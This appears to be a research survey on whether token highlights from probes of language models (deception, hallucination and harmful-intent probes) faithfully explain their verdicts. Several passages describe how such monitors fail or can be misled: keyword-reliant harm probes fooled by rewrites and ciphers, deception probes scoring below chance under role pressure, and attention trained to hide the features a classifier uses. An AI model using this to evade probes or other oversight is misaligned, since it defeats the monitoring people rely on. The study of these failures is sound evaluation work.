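*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a probe on a model that only reads other models' answers and judges whether the source documents support them. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth, at least 0.17 more than the same model achieved when asked directly. Hussain and Kantarcioglu may have found nothing on RAGTruth because they used only 500 examples. Part of the probe's success comes from recognising the kind of task, since some kinds in RAGTruth produce more hallucinations than others. The best result falls from 0.89 to 0.86 when it is averaged over separate tasks. This small drop suggests that most of the signal has another source, and a model that only reads the text can check an answer against documents.

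A reviewer looking for lies needs more than the reading model's own knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues' two models gave the same denial, and a third model shown only that denial would have no basis for telling the lie from the honest answer. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that predictors trained on several models' past answers matched probes built for a single model, which suggests that models have little privileged knowledge of their own correctness. That finding concerns errors, which a capable outsider may know as much about as the writer, so it is weaker evidence about deception, where the writer may know something that nobody else does.

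Researchers could test whether highlights follow style or knowledge by giving the same false sentences to several models that know different facts. If highlights follow style, every model's probe should mark the same invented citation, but if they follow knowledge, each probe should miss the errors that its own model believes. Models split words into tokens differently, which Gupta and Buscaldi handle by marking each error by its character positions and then finding which of each model's tokens overlap it.

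### Highlights that change with the training data

The scattered and near-uniform highlights from Apollo Research's deception probes prompted the April 2025 experiment. The researcher thought the probes might have learned accidental features of their training data, or that the model might really be processing something about deception throughout the passage, in which case the highlights would be right.

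If the second explanation is right, probes trained on different data for the same purpose should highlight the same words. But in the published heat-maps, a probe trained on role-play and one trained on pairs of instructions produced different patterns. The researcher compared a few examples by eye and did not measure the disagreement. Still, two different maps of the same passage cannot both show where the model registers deception, unless "deception" covers several things that the model represents separately.

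Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much such training choices matter. Their probes learn from factual statements that follow either an honest or a dishonest system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation. They trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of four choices and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained:

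| Training choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens to use | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement, because changing the prompts changes the kind of deception, while changing the facts changes only the content. A sceptic can instead attribute the same numbers to the prompt's wording. Only the prompt differs between the two classes in training, so a trace of its wording, carried forward by attention, would predict the labels perfectly. Under either explanation, the choice of prompt should matter most. The percentages also depend on how widely each choice varied, and the sweep on Gemma covered only three layers.

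Other results in the study support the view that the probes detect intent. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery, and six of the resulting probes gave strongly correlated scores even though their prompts were worded differently. On test scenarios generated for each type, the matching probe beat a generic one for 12 of the 16 types, but ranked among the best three for only 8. Another 34 pairs of prompts varied the phrasing of the instruction without targeting a type of deception. If performance varied as much among these as among the 16 types, that would support the sceptic.

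The training method also explains why such probes colour so much of a reply. Natarajan and colleagues drop the last five tokens of every statement to stop the probe from learning factual truth. For example, the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" without the word that makes the statement true or false. Every remaining token gets the label of its prompt, and no token gets a label for being false. This training rewards the probe for colouring a whole reply, not for peaking at a false word.

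In one of their examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answers a question about whether the company knew of software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The generic probe flags the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on prompts about overt lies classifies it as honest. Both read the same activations, so the disagreement comes entirely from the probes. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On a set of similar cases where models are under pressure to lie, the generic probe's AUROC was 0.37, which is worse than guessing.

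Hallucination probes can be similarly fragile. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that settings chosen on one dataset performed no better than chance on another, and suggests that current methods may overfit to peculiarities of the task.

### Probes that act as keyword detectors

The clearest cases of highlights that only look right come from probes for harmful requests. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes meant to detect help with biological and chemical weapons. The labels apply to whole exchanges, and the usual rules for pooling token scores let a few high-scoring tokens determine the verdict. The paper describes some of these probes as keyword extractors because their scores concentrate on a narrow set of striking words. In one example,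 a novelist asks for the name of a fictional disease and mentions "Neo-Ebola", and an existing probe flags the request. A highlight on "Neo-Ebola" would be plausible and would correctly explain the probe's verdict, even though that verdict is wrong.

To test this more widely, He and colleagues combined 64 dangerous-sounding terms with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues and translations, and kept the 448 prompts that another model rated clearly harmless. Every probe did worse on these than on the ordinary tests. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier got worse by a similar amount, so reliance on keywords is not unique to probes.

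In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that sentence patterns can also mislead probes. They replaced the harmful part of each request but kept its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes that had been almost perfect on the originals recognised only 8% to 37% of the rewrites as harmless. Rephrasing the harmless requests raised this to between 83% and 100%. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original task, so probes could do well on it without detecting harm.

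He and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens each and penalising uneven scores on harmless exchanges. This helped a great deal on their ordinary biological tests, but on the keyword prompts it added only 1.5 percentage points of AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B over the comparable earlier probe. The penalty also changes what the colours mean, because a smooth highlight partly reflects training against isolated spikes.

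The word "keyword" can mislead, though. He and colleagues also tested their probes on requests written in simple ciphers, such as one that swaps neighbouring letters, and the AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67. When they fine-tuned the language model to read the ciphers and left the probes unchanged, the AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. Matching spellings could not produce this improvement, so the probes must respond to what the model has decoded. They may still respond to any mention of Ebola, regardless of what the user wants.

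Falsity is harder to detect from vocabulary than harm is, because no word is false in itself. A probe needs context to tell "London" as a wrong answer from "London" as a right one. In long replies, though, the true and false entities are different words, so vocabulary could help much more. No published work runs keyword tests like these on falsity highlights.

### Control tasks and the shifted-label test

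Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

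On activations from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network also learned the control task well, so its accuracy on the real task reveals less about the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging probes.

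The method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that, in terms of information, there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about any property than the text does. For highlights, the question is therefore whether falsity is easier to read from the activations than other things a probe could have learned just as well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that the activations may themselves encode what the control task needs, in which case success on the control is not due to the probe alone. Word identity is an obvious example of such information.

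The April 2025 write-up's proposal to shift every label by one token is still untested. It can serve as a control task for highlights, but the direction of the shift matters.

Suppose the label moves one token earlier, from "London" to "is". The activation at "is" is the same in the true and false sentences, but its label is 1 in one and 0 in the other, so no probe can tell them apart. A probe that only recognised the word "London" would fail as badly as one that detected falsity, so this failure is not evidence in favour of highlights. Moving the label earlier is useful only as a check on the data. If a probe could separate the two copies of "is", the sentences must differ before the error.

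Shifting the label to a token after the false word is more informative, but it requires a sentence that continues past that word. The test could use "The capital of France is London, according to the guide" and the same sentence with "Paris", and move the label to the comma. The comma is the same in both sentences, so the probe can rely only on what attention has carried forward. If the probe does as well at the comma as at "London", the activations do not single out the false word, and the original highlight is sharp because of the annotators' labels. If it does much worse, the highlight's location may come from the model.

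Even then, a drop could occur simply because a word's identity is easiest to read at the word itself. The test therefore needs a control in the style of Hewitt and Liang. A researcher would assign each city a label by coin toss, keep that label in every sentence, and train probes to predict it at the city and at the comma. In an invented example, the AUROC for falsity falls from 0.95 to 0.75 between the two positions, and the AUROC for the coin-toss labels falls from 0.90 to 0.70. Because the drops are equal, the sharp highlight could reflect only that the word's identity becomes harder to read after the word. A much larger drop for falsity than for the coin-toss labels would be evidence that the model registers the error at that token.

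Another control can identify a probe that only finds where the answer goes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes on activations from chains of reasoning, where later positions differ systematically from earlier ones. It shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, trains a second probe on the shuffled labels, and subtracts that probe's AUROC from the original's. The difference averaged 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, so those probes detected more than position. For highlights, researchers could shuffle the labels among the answer words, including "London" and "Paris". A probe that only finds the answer would have an AUROC of about 0.98 with either set of labels, so the difference would be about zero.

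### Evidence that probes use more than vocabulary

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* partly answers the sceptic. Popovic and Färber trained linear probes to recognise which of 16 relations holds between two entities. Each probe takes as input the vectors that the model's attention heads add at the position just before the second entity. Each vector is a sum of contributions from the preceding tokens, so the probe's preference for one relation over the others can be divided exactly among those tokens. A token's share is called its TokenScore.

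Popovic and Färber then tested whether the tokens with high shares were simply the typical words for the relation. They rated how characteristic each word was of a relation by comparing its frequency in that relation's five training examples with its frequency in the other examples. Across four models, the average rank correlation between these ratings and the TokenScores was only 0.095 to 0.115, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. In 5.3% to 7.7% of the wrong predictions, the ratings and TokenScores matched strongly, which suggests that a typical word caused the error.

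A third figure is less reassuring, since between 47.5% and 49.1% of the positive TokenScore fell on words typical of the predicted relation. Whether that is a lot depends on how many of the words in a sentence count as typical. Ratings from five examples are also noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. Popovic and Färber conclude that vocabulary may contribute but does not appear to be the main driver, which seems fair. They add that TokenScore explains the probe's decision, not the model's own computation.

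Computer code provides a more direct test, because a tiny edit can break a program and leave its style intact. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) used small changes in meaning to test probes that predict whether generated code will work. The results support a link between the probes' predictions and correctness that surface style does not fully explain. However, the probes did not consistently outperform the models' own confidence. The models also differ from those in most probe research because they generate text by repeatedly revising a partly hidden sequence.

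Researchers could easily adapt the relation study to falsity highlights. They would rate each word by how much more often it appears in hallucinated entities than in supported ones, then correlate the ratings with the probe's token scores on new replies. A high correlation would support the sceptic, while a low one would rule out simple vocabulary as the explanation for the scores, though not subtler cues such as style. Obeso and colleagues have already released their labelled replies, which are the main data this test needs.

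## The view that a highlight is one explanation among several

Even if a probe passes every test for reliance on vocabulary, its highlight may not be the only reasonable one for a text. Suppose two probes detect false sentences equally well, but one highlights only "London" and the other highlights all of "the capital of France is London". On the middle view, each highlight may be a fair explanation of how its probe classified the sentence, but it is a mistake to treat either as the only explanation.

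Researchers debated the same possibility in 2019, when they asked whether attention weights explain a text classifier's decisions. Their tests also apply to probes, with some changes.

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied classifiers that work much like an attention probe. An encoder turns each word into a vector, attention gives each vector a weight, and a final layer makes a prediction from the weighted average. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a network that reads text in both directions, so each word's vector also contains information from the rest of the text. For comparison, they used an averaging encoder, which processes each word on its own.

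If the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with two such measures, using Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation. The gradient is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and leave-one-out is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the weights' correlation with the gradients was 0.37 for the BiLSTM and about 0.65 for the averaging encoder. The gap was wider on posts about baseball and hockey, where the correlation was 0.08 to 0.13 for the BiLSTM and about 0.65 for the averaging encoder.

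Long texts contain many unimportant words, and ranking these words arbitrarily lowers any rank correlation. Jain and Wallace accept this, but point out that correlations were much higher for the averaging encoder on the same texts. Gradients and leave-one-out also generally agreed with each other more than either agreed with the BiLSTM's attention weights.

In the averaging encoder, the vector for "waste" contains only that word, so the weight on the vector applies to the word alone. In the BiLSTM, the same vector may contain information from anywhere in the review. A language model's activations are like the BiLSTM's vectors, except that they can't contain information from later tokens. An attention probe's weight on "London" therefore shows where the probe read its evidence, but that evidence may have come from an earlier word. *DePass* (2025) describes a way to trace a truth probe's score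 back to such words. Nobody has published Jain and Wallace's correlations for truth or deception probes, so 0.37 is a reason for caution but can't be used as an estimate for those probes.

Jain and Wallace also replaced the weights while keeping the vectors the same. In one negative review, "waste" had a high weight, but randomly shuffling all the weights changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01. For this review, they found a set that highlighted "was" instead of "waste". On many texts, the new weights were almost as different from the originals as two sets of weights can be. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words identified the positive cases and moving weight off them changed the prediction.

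Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Let f be an attention probe's verdict before the sigmoid, aᵢ the weight on token i, and vᵢ that token's score, which is called its value in an attention probe. Then f is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Suppose an invented probe reads only three tokens, "France", "is" and "London", with values of 1, −2 and 4:

| Weight on "France" | Weight on "is" | Weight on "London" | Verdict f |
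|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.0 |

The weights must sum to one, and the weighted values must sum to f. With N tokens, these two equations leave up to N − 2 weights free to vary, as long as none is negative. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so other weights very likely give the same prediction.

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. This makes original and replacement weights identical if they give the same output. For a probe with one set of weights and one output, however, the remaining weights depend on the tokens only through their values, so showing them adds little to showing the scores. In the example above, each token is left with a weight of one third. The remaining weights can also be negative,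 although Naim and Asher argue that they never are. With values of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, their method gives about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09.

Attention weights matter least when every token has a similar value, because a weighted average of equal values is the same whatever the weights. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) passed each word's vector through the final layer separately. In an ordinary BiLSTM classifier, they found that most words in an example sentence gave nearly the same prediction as the whole sentence. They then trained the encoder to keep each vector close to its own word. On IMDB, shuffling the weights now lowered the F1 score by 43 points instead of 13, while the score with the original weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. This remedy isn't available for a probe trained on an unchanged language model, so deception probes that colour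 a whole reply almost evenly may have attention weights that make little difference.

### Existence and exclusivity

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the conclusions drawn from replacing the weights. A trained part of the classifier computes the weights from the vectors. Jain and Wallace bypassed that part and chose new numbers separately for each text, so they did not show that any actual model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that an alternative explanation should come from another model trained to produce different weights on every text.

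They also argue that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists. A film review may contain three damning sentences, any of which justifies a negative prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this possibility but think a model should then highlight all three.

This disagreement matters more for some uses of a highlight than for others. A reviewer who wants to find one lie in a long reply needs only one correct highlight, but skipping the uncoloured passages assumes that no other highlight would have coloured them, so the reviewer then needs the highlight to be the only explanation.

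Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. They first trained classifiers with equal weights on all words. The F1 score fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. They dropped the news tasks from the later tests because weights that a classifier doesn't need are unlikely to explain its predictions.

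They then trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary when no one is trying to change them. The weights stayed similar on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They varied widely on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are less surprising.

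For the third test, they gave fixed weights to a simple classifier that sees each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this classifier too. The table shows its F1 scores with different weights:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
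| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The rivals in the last row come from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original's predictions while making their attention weights as different as possible. On IMDB, the rival in the table had an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original's 0.902, and its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.693. So a single trained model can make the same predictions with very different weights, although these differed less from the original's than the weights Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time.

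On IMDB, the simple classifier did worse with the rival's weights than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training teaches the attention component something meaningful about words. That seems right, but it does not show that the original model's weights are more faithful to that model than the rival's weights are to the rival. Both models predicted equally well using their own weights. The test measures whether weights mark words that are informative by themselves, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

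### What happens when a token is left out

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some of the attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. For an attention probe, this is the same as leaving those tokens out of the pooling, and the result has a simple formula.

Without token j, the weighted values sum to f − aⱼvⱼ and the remaining weights sum to 1 − aⱼ. Rescaling the weights means dividing by that total, so the new verdict is

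f₋ⱼ = (f − aⱼvⱼ) / (1 − aⱼ)

Subtracting this from f shows how far the verdict falls:

f − f₋ⱼ = aⱼ(vⱼ − f) / (1 − aⱼ)

With the first set of weights from the three-token example, where f is 1.0, the results are:

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Verdict without it | Fall in verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| is | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
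| London | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A highlight that shows only the weights would make "France" brightest, although leaving it out changes nothing. It would also colour "is" and "London" equally, although they push the verdict in opposite directions. Weight times value is better because it ranks "London" first, gives "is" the correct sign, and its scores add up to the verdict.

But weight times value still gives "France" 0.6, because it measures contributions from zero, and the choice of zero is partly a convention. Suppose someone adds 10 to every value and raises the probe's cut-off by 10. Every text gets the same classification, but weight times value is now 6.6 for "France", 1.6 for "is" and 2.8 for "London", so "France" becomes the brightest token. The fall in the verdict doesn't change, because it depends on how far a token's value is from f. This fall takes almost no computation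 to find, so it may be the best of these quantities to display. However, it measures the effect of removing a token's activation, not of deleting the word from the text.

Serrano and Smith's results also favour values over weights. In their hierarchical models, whose final attention layer weighs whole sentences, they removed either the sentence with the highest weight or a random one. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision. They then removed items one at a time, in order of either weight or gradient, until the decision changed. For every model whose encoder mixed in context, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight order did. For models without such an encoder, the weight order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

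The gradient here measures how the output responds to a change in one weight. For an attention probe's output, this gradient is vⱼ, the token's value, so ranking by gradient times weight means ranking by weight times value. In Serrano and Smith's tests, ranking by gradient times weight often did slightly better still. Their classifiers chose among five or ten categories, so the results support using this ranking for probes only by analogy.

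Many recent probes have no single set of weights to display. Kramár and colleagues describe attention probes with several heads, each with its own weights and values. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) train probes to detect when a model has relied on a hint. These probes also combine scores from several layers. Adding up weight times value across heads and layers can still give one number per token, whereas averaging the weights would ignore the values each head multiplies them by.

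### Weights trained to mislead

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed that a developer can hide what a classifier relies on. Their classifiers read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. They removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender a useful clue. A BiLSTM was 96.4% accurate and put about half of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr". The researchers then retrained it with a penalty for attention to those words. That attention fell to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model that never saw the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the retrained model was still using gender.

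Three graduate students looked at highlights from both models. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the retrained model's. They also rated the misleading highlights almost as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the information got through, using another task that depended entirely on pronouns. The BiLSTM had copied the information into neighbouring words' vectors, so it was still right more than 99% of the time when they set the weights on the pronouns to zero. A simpler model without context could not copy it this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead made the pronouns' vectors much larger, so that tiny weights were enough.

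Multiplying each weight by its value would expose the enlarged vectors, because a tiny weight times a huge value is still a large contribution, but it would miss the copying, because the contribution then comes from a different token. In a language model, attention has already copied information between tokens before any probe reads the activations. A developer could therefore train an attention probe with a similar penalty to avoid "London" and read the error from the next comma, without altering the language model. No published work has tried this with a falsehood probe. Even without a malicious developer, training a probe only for accuracy does not favor "London" over the comma if both give the same verdict.

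### Applying the tests to probes

Comparing an attention probe with a mean-pooled one is close to the equal-weights test, and Bajwa and Poesio provide the numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. These are AUROCs on texts unlike the training data:

| Test set | Mean pooling | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, same answer in two scenarios | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, role-play | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High-stakes conversations | 0.774 | 0.755 |
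| Sycophancy about arithmetic | 0.825 | 0.861 |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap in every row. On this evidence, the deception probe's attention weights are not worth interpreting, though its token scores may be. The case for interpreting the weights is stronger for sycophancy, where the replies usually differ in one word. The comparison is imperfect because Bajwa and Poesio fitted the two kinds of probe with different optimisation methods. In *Attention Probes*, a post by the research group EleutherAI, the choice of optimiser alone affected how well mean-pooled probes did. In the same post, one-head attention probes had mixed results against mean-pooled probes, but eight-head ones mostly did better.

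Retraining from new random starting points makes sense for attention probes, because their training can end in different solutions. Bajwa and Poesio trained each of their probes three times, but their published weights are averages over those runs, which hide any disagreement between them. Ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has only one best solution, so the starting point makes no difference, and a researcher would have to change the training examples instead.

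*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compares ten probes that detect toxic text, each trained on a different sample of 500 examples from the same data. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.25, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and most random pairs in a space with thousands of dimensions score near 0. The probes' directions were therefore more similar than most random pairs but still quite different. Their highlights may be more alike than this suggests, since two directions give the same scores if they differ only along dimensions in which activations never vary. Comparing the scores token by token on new texts would be a better test.

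Testing highlights by giving them to a classifier that sees words without context works less well for falsehood than for film reviews, because no word is false in itself. Even a perfect highlight could fail to help such a classifier, and one that did help might only show that the probe had picked out words that often appear in false statements, as the sceptic suspects. A fairer test would give the highlighted words to a second language model that can see the context, and compare its judgements with those it makes from the same number of random words. This would measure whether the highlight is informative, but not whether it is faithful to the probe.

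It is easy to construct a second probe that is equally accurate on the training texts but gives different highlights. Suppose a mean-pooled linear probe with direction w is trained on 600 texts, each represented by its average activation, a vector of 8,192 numbers. At least 7,592 independent directions are perpendicular to all 600 averages, and adding any such direction u to w leaves every training verdict unchanged. But it changes the score of a token with activation h by u·h, and these changes only have to average to zero over each text. Penalties on large weights favour the probe without the added u, so they help determine which of the many possible highlights the reviewer sees.

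This does not meet Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, because the rival must also work on new texts, where the changes might no longer cancel. Researchers could train a probe to match the original's verdicts while making its token scores as different as possible, then compare the two on held-out texts. If every accurate rival highlighted nearly the same words, the highlight would depend little on arbitrary choices in training. No one has published this test for truth or deception probes. Training on labels for single tokens would leave a rival much less freedom to differ, but the agreement would then come partly from the annotators' labels.

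### Where the comparison with attention fails

Attention weights help produce the prediction they are supposed to explain, whereas a probe's weights help produce only the probe's verdict, because the language model wrote its text without them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that attention is trained together with the rest of the classifier therefore supports treating a highlight as an explanation of the probe, but not of the language model.

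Disagreement between explanations also means something different for probes. Many equally good models can have different inner workings, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that neural networks with almost identical performance sometimes relied on different parts of the input. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary model from such a set. When two retrained classifiers give different attention maps, both maps may be right, since they describe different models.

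Two probes on the same language model can likewise have different highlights that are each faithful to their own probe's verdict. But as with the deception probes whose heat-maps disagreed, both probes read the same model, so both highlights can be right about it only if it registers the falsehood in more than one place, for instance at "London" and again at the full stop.

Conflicting highlights from equally accurate probes are therefore stronger evidence against a highlight than conflicting attention maps are against attention. Agreement between probes is weaker evidence for a highlight, because probes trained on the same labels may rely on the same shortcut. Developers could train several probes on different samples and show how much their scores vary at each token, so reviewers can see which colours depend on the choice of probe.

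## Does removing the highlighted tokens remove the evidence?

Several probes might highlight the same words even if those words had little effect on any probe's prediction. Removing the highlighted words and checking whether the prediction changes is a more direct test. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a benchmark for text classifiers. The benchmark also scores how well an explanation matches the words people would mark, and an explanation can score well on that measure even if its words hardly affect the prediction.

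### Agreement with human rationales

ERASER combines seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer, known as rationales. Texts average 16 tokens in e-SNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and 4,761 in Evidence Inference, a set of articles about clinical trials. FEVER is the closest to detecting falsehoods, because the classifier decides whether source texts support or refute a claim. In three of the datasets, the original annotators had marked enough evidence to justify the answer but not necessarily all of it, so DeYoung and colleagues collected complete rationales for some or all of the test texts.

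The benchmark measures agreement in three ways. Token F1 combines precision, the share of highlighted tokens that the annotator marked, with recall, the share of marked tokens that the highlight includes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Intersection-over-union (IOU) F1 compares phrases by dividing the number of tokens two phrases share by the number that appear in either, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) needs no cut-off between coloured and uncoloured tokens, because it ranks tokens from highest to lowest score and tracks precision and recall down the whole ranking. A ranking with every marked token at the top scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of tokens that the annotator marked.

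In the sentence "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London", a probe might highlight only "London". If the annotator also marked only "London", the highlight has a token F1 of 1 and its phrase counts as a match. If the annotator marked "the capital of France is London", precision is still 1 but recall is 1/6, so the token F1 falls to 0.29 and the phrase no longer counts as a match. The scores differ only because the annotator marked a longer span.

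Real annotators differ in this way. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) asked four people to mark the relevant words in texts from eight tasks. On seven of the tasks, agreement was between 0.29 and 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, only three texts per task went to all four people. ERASER's annotators agreed more, scoring 0.62 to 0.85 on a similar scale.

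Even perfect agreement between the highlights and human annotations would show only that the highlights are plausible. DeYoung and colleagues point out that such agreement does not show whether the classifier relied on the marked words. Agreement is even weaker evidence for probes trained on token-level labels, because it mostly measures how well the training worked.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

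To test faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues edit the text and run the classifier again. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted class for the text x, and let r be the rationale. The two measures are

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because the classifier loses confidence when the rationale is removed, and low sufficiency, because the classifier stays confident when it sees only the rationale. If comprehensiveness is negative, removing the supposed evidence made the classifier more confident.

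Token scores do not say where the rationale ends. DeYoung and colleagues therefore take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results:

comprehensiveness = [1/(K + 1)] × Σₖ [m(x) − m(x without rₖ)], for k = 0, 1, …, K

Here K is 5, rₖ contains all tokens down to the k-th cut-off, and r₀ is empty. They compute sufficiency the same way, but give the classifier only rₖ. They also compute both measures for random token orders, averaged over ten runs, because removing half of any text is likely to disturb a classifier.

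*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a simpler version that records only whether the prediction changes. It removes the same number of tokens for each method and for the random baseline. This test suits a probe used as an alarm, where a reviewer mainly cares whether the flag disappears, but it misses any change in the probe's score that doesn't cross the cut-off.

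Agreement and comprehensiveness often rank explanations differently. The table shows three of the seven datasets. LIME perturbs the text many times and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses.

| Source of token scores | Movie reviews, AUPRC | Movie reviews, comprehensiveness | MultiRC, AUPRC | MultiRC, comprehensiveness | CoS-E, AUPRC | CoS-E, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
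| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.208 | 0.213 | 0.544 | 0.223 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.594 | 0.072 |

On CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, LIME agreed with people less than random scores did, yet removing its top words lowered the classifier's confidence three times as much as removing the words random scores ranked highest. Attention weights agreed best with people on all three datasets, but on MultiRC and CoS-E, removing the words they marked had little more effect than removing random ones. On FEVER and e-SNLI, however, LIME led on both measures. LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of removing the top words, because it finds important words in a similar way, by perturbing the text.

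Tropeano and colleagues applied these measures to five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters while removing attention layers one at a time. Both measures sometimes changed substantially even when accuracy held steady, so an explanation's score on one version of a model may not hold for another.

### Human rationales can fail too

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reports the same tests on words that people had marked, using six datasets and four kinds of classifier. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the classifiers, average comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. In five of the six datasets, RoBERTa also did worse than simpler classifiers when given only the marked words.

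Individual examples show several causes. In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one, and removing it lowered the predicted probability of a personal attack by just 0.001. In another example, a man "sits on a couch" and the claim is that he "is laying down". The annotator marked the conflicting words, but the classifier lost nearly all confidence in its answer when given only those words. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the classifier not having learned that the two verbs conflict. In a harmless comment, the annotator marked nothing. The classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so this empty rationale looked almost perfectly sufficient.

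Carton and colleagues correct for such a bias by dividing comprehensiveness by the difference between the classifier's confidence on the full text and its confidence on an empty one. An empty text leaves no activations to pool, so a probe would need another baseline, such as its score on a neutral sentence.

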